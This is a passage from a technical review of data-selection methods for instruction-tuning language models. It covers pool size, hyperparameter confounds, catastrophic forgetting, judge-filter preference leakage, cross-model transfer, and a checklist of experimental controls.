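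Enlarging the pool at a fixed budget also makes selection more extreme. Choosing 10,000 examples means taking the top 5% of a pool of 200,000, but the top 0.17% of a pool of 5.8 million. Suppose 1% of each pool consists of garbled examples that the score wrongly ranks highest. The smaller pool has 2,000 of them, which fill a fifth of the selected set. The larger pool has 58,000, more than enough to fill the whole set. A random draw of 10,000 from either pool would contain about 100.

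A score based on similarity to a target can benefit from a larger pool, because it has more close matches. The benefit depends on the query set, as the Arena Hard result shows.

### Training settings can decide which data look better

In *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, Moon, Seo and Lim (2025) compared LIMA's 1,000 examples with the 1,000 longest in Alpaca. They trained Llama 2 7B on each set under 16 combinations of learning rate, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of epochs, and used GPT-4o to compare the answers. They list five combinations that would support the claim that the Alpaca set is better and two that would support the claim that LIMA's is.

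The settings could matter more than the data. With LIMA as the training set for both, one combination of settings beat another by 142 to 31 on 180 prompts. The best settings also differed between models. For the Alpaca set, one combination lost to the reference settings by 96 to 75 with Llama 2 7B but beat them by 129 to 45 with Mistral 7B.

Most earlier studies had trained Llama 2 7B on such small sets for three epochs, while the best settings in this test used 15. This difference matters most in comparisons between a subset and the full pool. At a batch size of 128, three epochs on 1,000 examples give the model 24 updates, while three epochs on Alpaca's 52,000 give it about 1,220. If both runs use the same settings, the subset may score lower because the model has barely trained on it, or higher because the run on the full pool went on too long.

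Moon and colleagues recommend finding good settings for each dataset and comparing the best results. When each dataset was used with its best settings, the Alpaca set was arguably better, as its creators had reported. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) uses a compromise that needs less compute. It chooses learning rates on random subsets and applies them to every method, which at least prevents the tuning from favouring the new method.

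### Losing skills outside the target

A training set that improves one skill can weaken others, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. *Learn More, Forget Less* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents GrADS, a method meant to reduce this forgetting. GrADS trains the model on the whole pool for one epoch, records the size of each example's gradient at the embedding and output layers, and keeps the examples with the most common sizes. Very small gradients suggest the model already knows the material, and very large ones suggest noise.

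They fine-tuned Qwen1.5 7B Chat on Chinese medical questions, then tested it on a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

| Training data | GSM8K, all parameters trained | GSM8K, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| Full medical dataset | 1.9 | 22.6 |
| Random half | 2.9 | 33.1 |
| Half chosen by GrADS | 4.7 | 44.8 |

With full-parameter training, GrADS more than doubled the maths score obtained by training on all the data, but the model could still do almost no maths. Switching to LoRA preserved far more of the model's ability than data selection did. Adding GrADS to LoRA gave a useful further gain on medical data, but not in every domain. After LoRA training on financial questions, the score on C-Eval, a Chinese multi-subject exam, fell from 65.2 to 50.8 with a random half of the questions and to 27.6 with the half that GrADS chose.

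Whether a training step will damage another skill depends on the gradient's direction, so the gradient's size cannot predict it. Suppose the gradient of the loss on general tasks is (1, 0), the learning rate is 0.1, and two medical examples have gradients of similar size, (0.2, 1) and (−0.6, 1). By TracIn's dot-product estimate, training on the first lowers the general loss by 0.02, and training on the second raises it by 0.06.

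*Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called OGS. A small model computes gradients for the pool and compares them with the average gradient of 400 general examples. OGS favours domain data whose gradients are nearly at right angles to that average, and mixes in general examples on which domain training would otherwise harm performance. The table gives averages over three domain tests (medicine, law and finance) and three general ones (GSM8K, MMLU and the science test ARC-Challenge), after training on 10% of the domain data.

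| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, domain | Llama 3.1 8B, general | Qwen3 8B, domain | Qwen3 8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 47.9 | 59.0 | 51.9 | 69.1 |
| LESS 10% | 55.3 | 55.6 | 59.0 | 64.6 |
| GrADS 10% | 55.8 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 70.5 |
| OGS 10% | 57.9 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Full data | 61.6 | 53.1 | 66.0 | 60.3 |

Compared with random selection, LESS raised the domain scores by more than seven points but lowered the general scores by three to five. General scores were lowest after training on the full dataset, so a large part of the protection against forgetting comes from training on less data. The comparison omits the models' scores before fine-tuning, so it is impossible to tell whether OGS prevented forgetting or only reduced it.

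OGS also had an advantage on the general tests because its 400 general examples include training questions for GSM8K and MMLU. Only ARC-Challenge is a fully separate check. On that test, Qwen3 8B scored 74.9 with OGS, 73.5 with GrADS and 72.1 with random data. In an ablation, mixing the chosen general examples with unfiltered domain data gave a general average of 71.8, almost as high as the full method's, but a domain average of only 52.0. The same ablation lists the full method's domain average as 60.2 instead of 62.1, so small differences between these figures are weak evidence.

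### Judges that share a taste

A gain can also reflect preferences shared by the model that filters the data and the model that grades the results, as may have happened with AlpaGasus. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judge models favoured students trained on data from a model related to the judge, especially on subjective questions. The study looked at models that write data rather than filter it, so it makes a similar bias from filtering plausible but doesn't measure it.

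Length is the easiest shared preference to examine. Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. GPT-4 judged this model better than one trained on the examples that ChatGPT had rated highest, with a winning score of 1.41, where 1 means parity. Shen then read 50 of the answers that GPT-4 had preferred to those of the model trained on the full dataset. In 33 cases, both answers met the request about equally well and GPT-4 chose the more detailed one. In four others, it chose a worse answer because that answer was more detailed.

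When GPT-4 was told to ignore length, 94% of its verdicts stayed the same. Shen takes this as a sign that the results are not biased, but the verdicts would also stay the same if GPT-4 could not follow the instruction. Benchmark scores that involve no judge are more convincing. The average across seven benchmarks was 47.4 for the model before fine-tuning, 47.9 after training on random data, 48.1 with data chosen by ChatGPT and 49.9 with the longest responses.

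A developer can measure how much of a gain comes from taste shared by the filter and the judge by filtering data with each of two judges and scoring the results with both. Suppose data filtered by judge A beat random data by 8 points under judge A and 3 under judge B, while data filtered by judge B beat random data by 2 points under A and 7 under B. The average gain is 7.5 points when the same judge filters and scores, and 2.5 when different judges do, so about 5 points reflect shared taste.

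### Other models and newer pools

Gains from data selection seem to transfer better between model families than between pools. Ivison and colleagues had eight models select data from a pool of 100,000 and trained eight models on each selection. Averaged over the trained models, the scores ranged only from 60.5 to 63.0, and the best selector was Llama 2 7B, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter models. The comparison did not include randomly selected data, so it shows that the selectors performed similarly but not that all of them were useful. In the GrADS experiments, Llama 3 8B matched the reference medical answers better when trained on data chosen by Qwen1.5 1.8B than when trained on random data, and slightly better than when trained on data it had chosen itself.

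*Rethinking Data Selection*, the 2026 edition of the random-selection paper, reports that the best difficulty score varied with the dataset but not with the model. The best amount of data also varies. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (2026) found that its method worked best with 50% of one instruction dataset and 80% of another. A cut-off from a published paper is therefore a poor guide to a new pool.

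Whether less data is better can also depend on the model. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compares training on 10,000 random examples with training on the full dataset for three pools, averaging over five seeds. On all three pools, the random sets scored 0.7 to 2.7 points higher than the full dataset with Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, but 1.1 to 1.6 points lower with Llama 3 8B Instruct.

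Some recent methods pass a harder test. *H-MSAE* (2026) selects 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in the Tulu 3 mixture to cover many different concepts. It beat both random selection and the full mixture at three model sizes, in experiments repeated with three seeds. The gains were larger on subjective evaluations than on objective ones, a pattern that shared taste would also produce. Han and Huang also found that results depended on the test, with IFD ahead of DEITA on AlpacaEval 2 but behind it on BBH.

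### Checks a reader should demand

1. **Several random draws.** The five draws for Llama 3 8B on OpenHermes ranged from 51.6 to 54.0. A method that scored 53 would look useful against one draw and harmful against another. If the pool has several sources, the baselines should include a balanced draw.
2. **The untrained model.** Its score should appear beside every test result.
3. **Tuned settings for each arm.** The selected, random and full datasets should each get the same number of trials, with a validation set deciding between them.
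4. **A second pool and a second model family.** The second pool should differ in size and sources, and the researchers should fix the scoring rule and cut-offs before seeing its results. At least one model should be a recent base model.
5. **Held-out skills.** Some tests should cover abilities that played no part in the selection, including in any set of examples meant to protect general skills.
6. **An independent judge.** It should come from a different developer than the filter. Tests with checkable answers should point the same way.
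7. **Seeds and intervals.** With a spread like that of the OpenHermes draws, each arm needs about seven runs to estimate a difference to within one point either way. The number of test questions adds its own uncertainty. At 50% accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the 95% interval for the difference between two models is nearly four points either way if their errors are independent, though comparing the models question by question usually narrows it.
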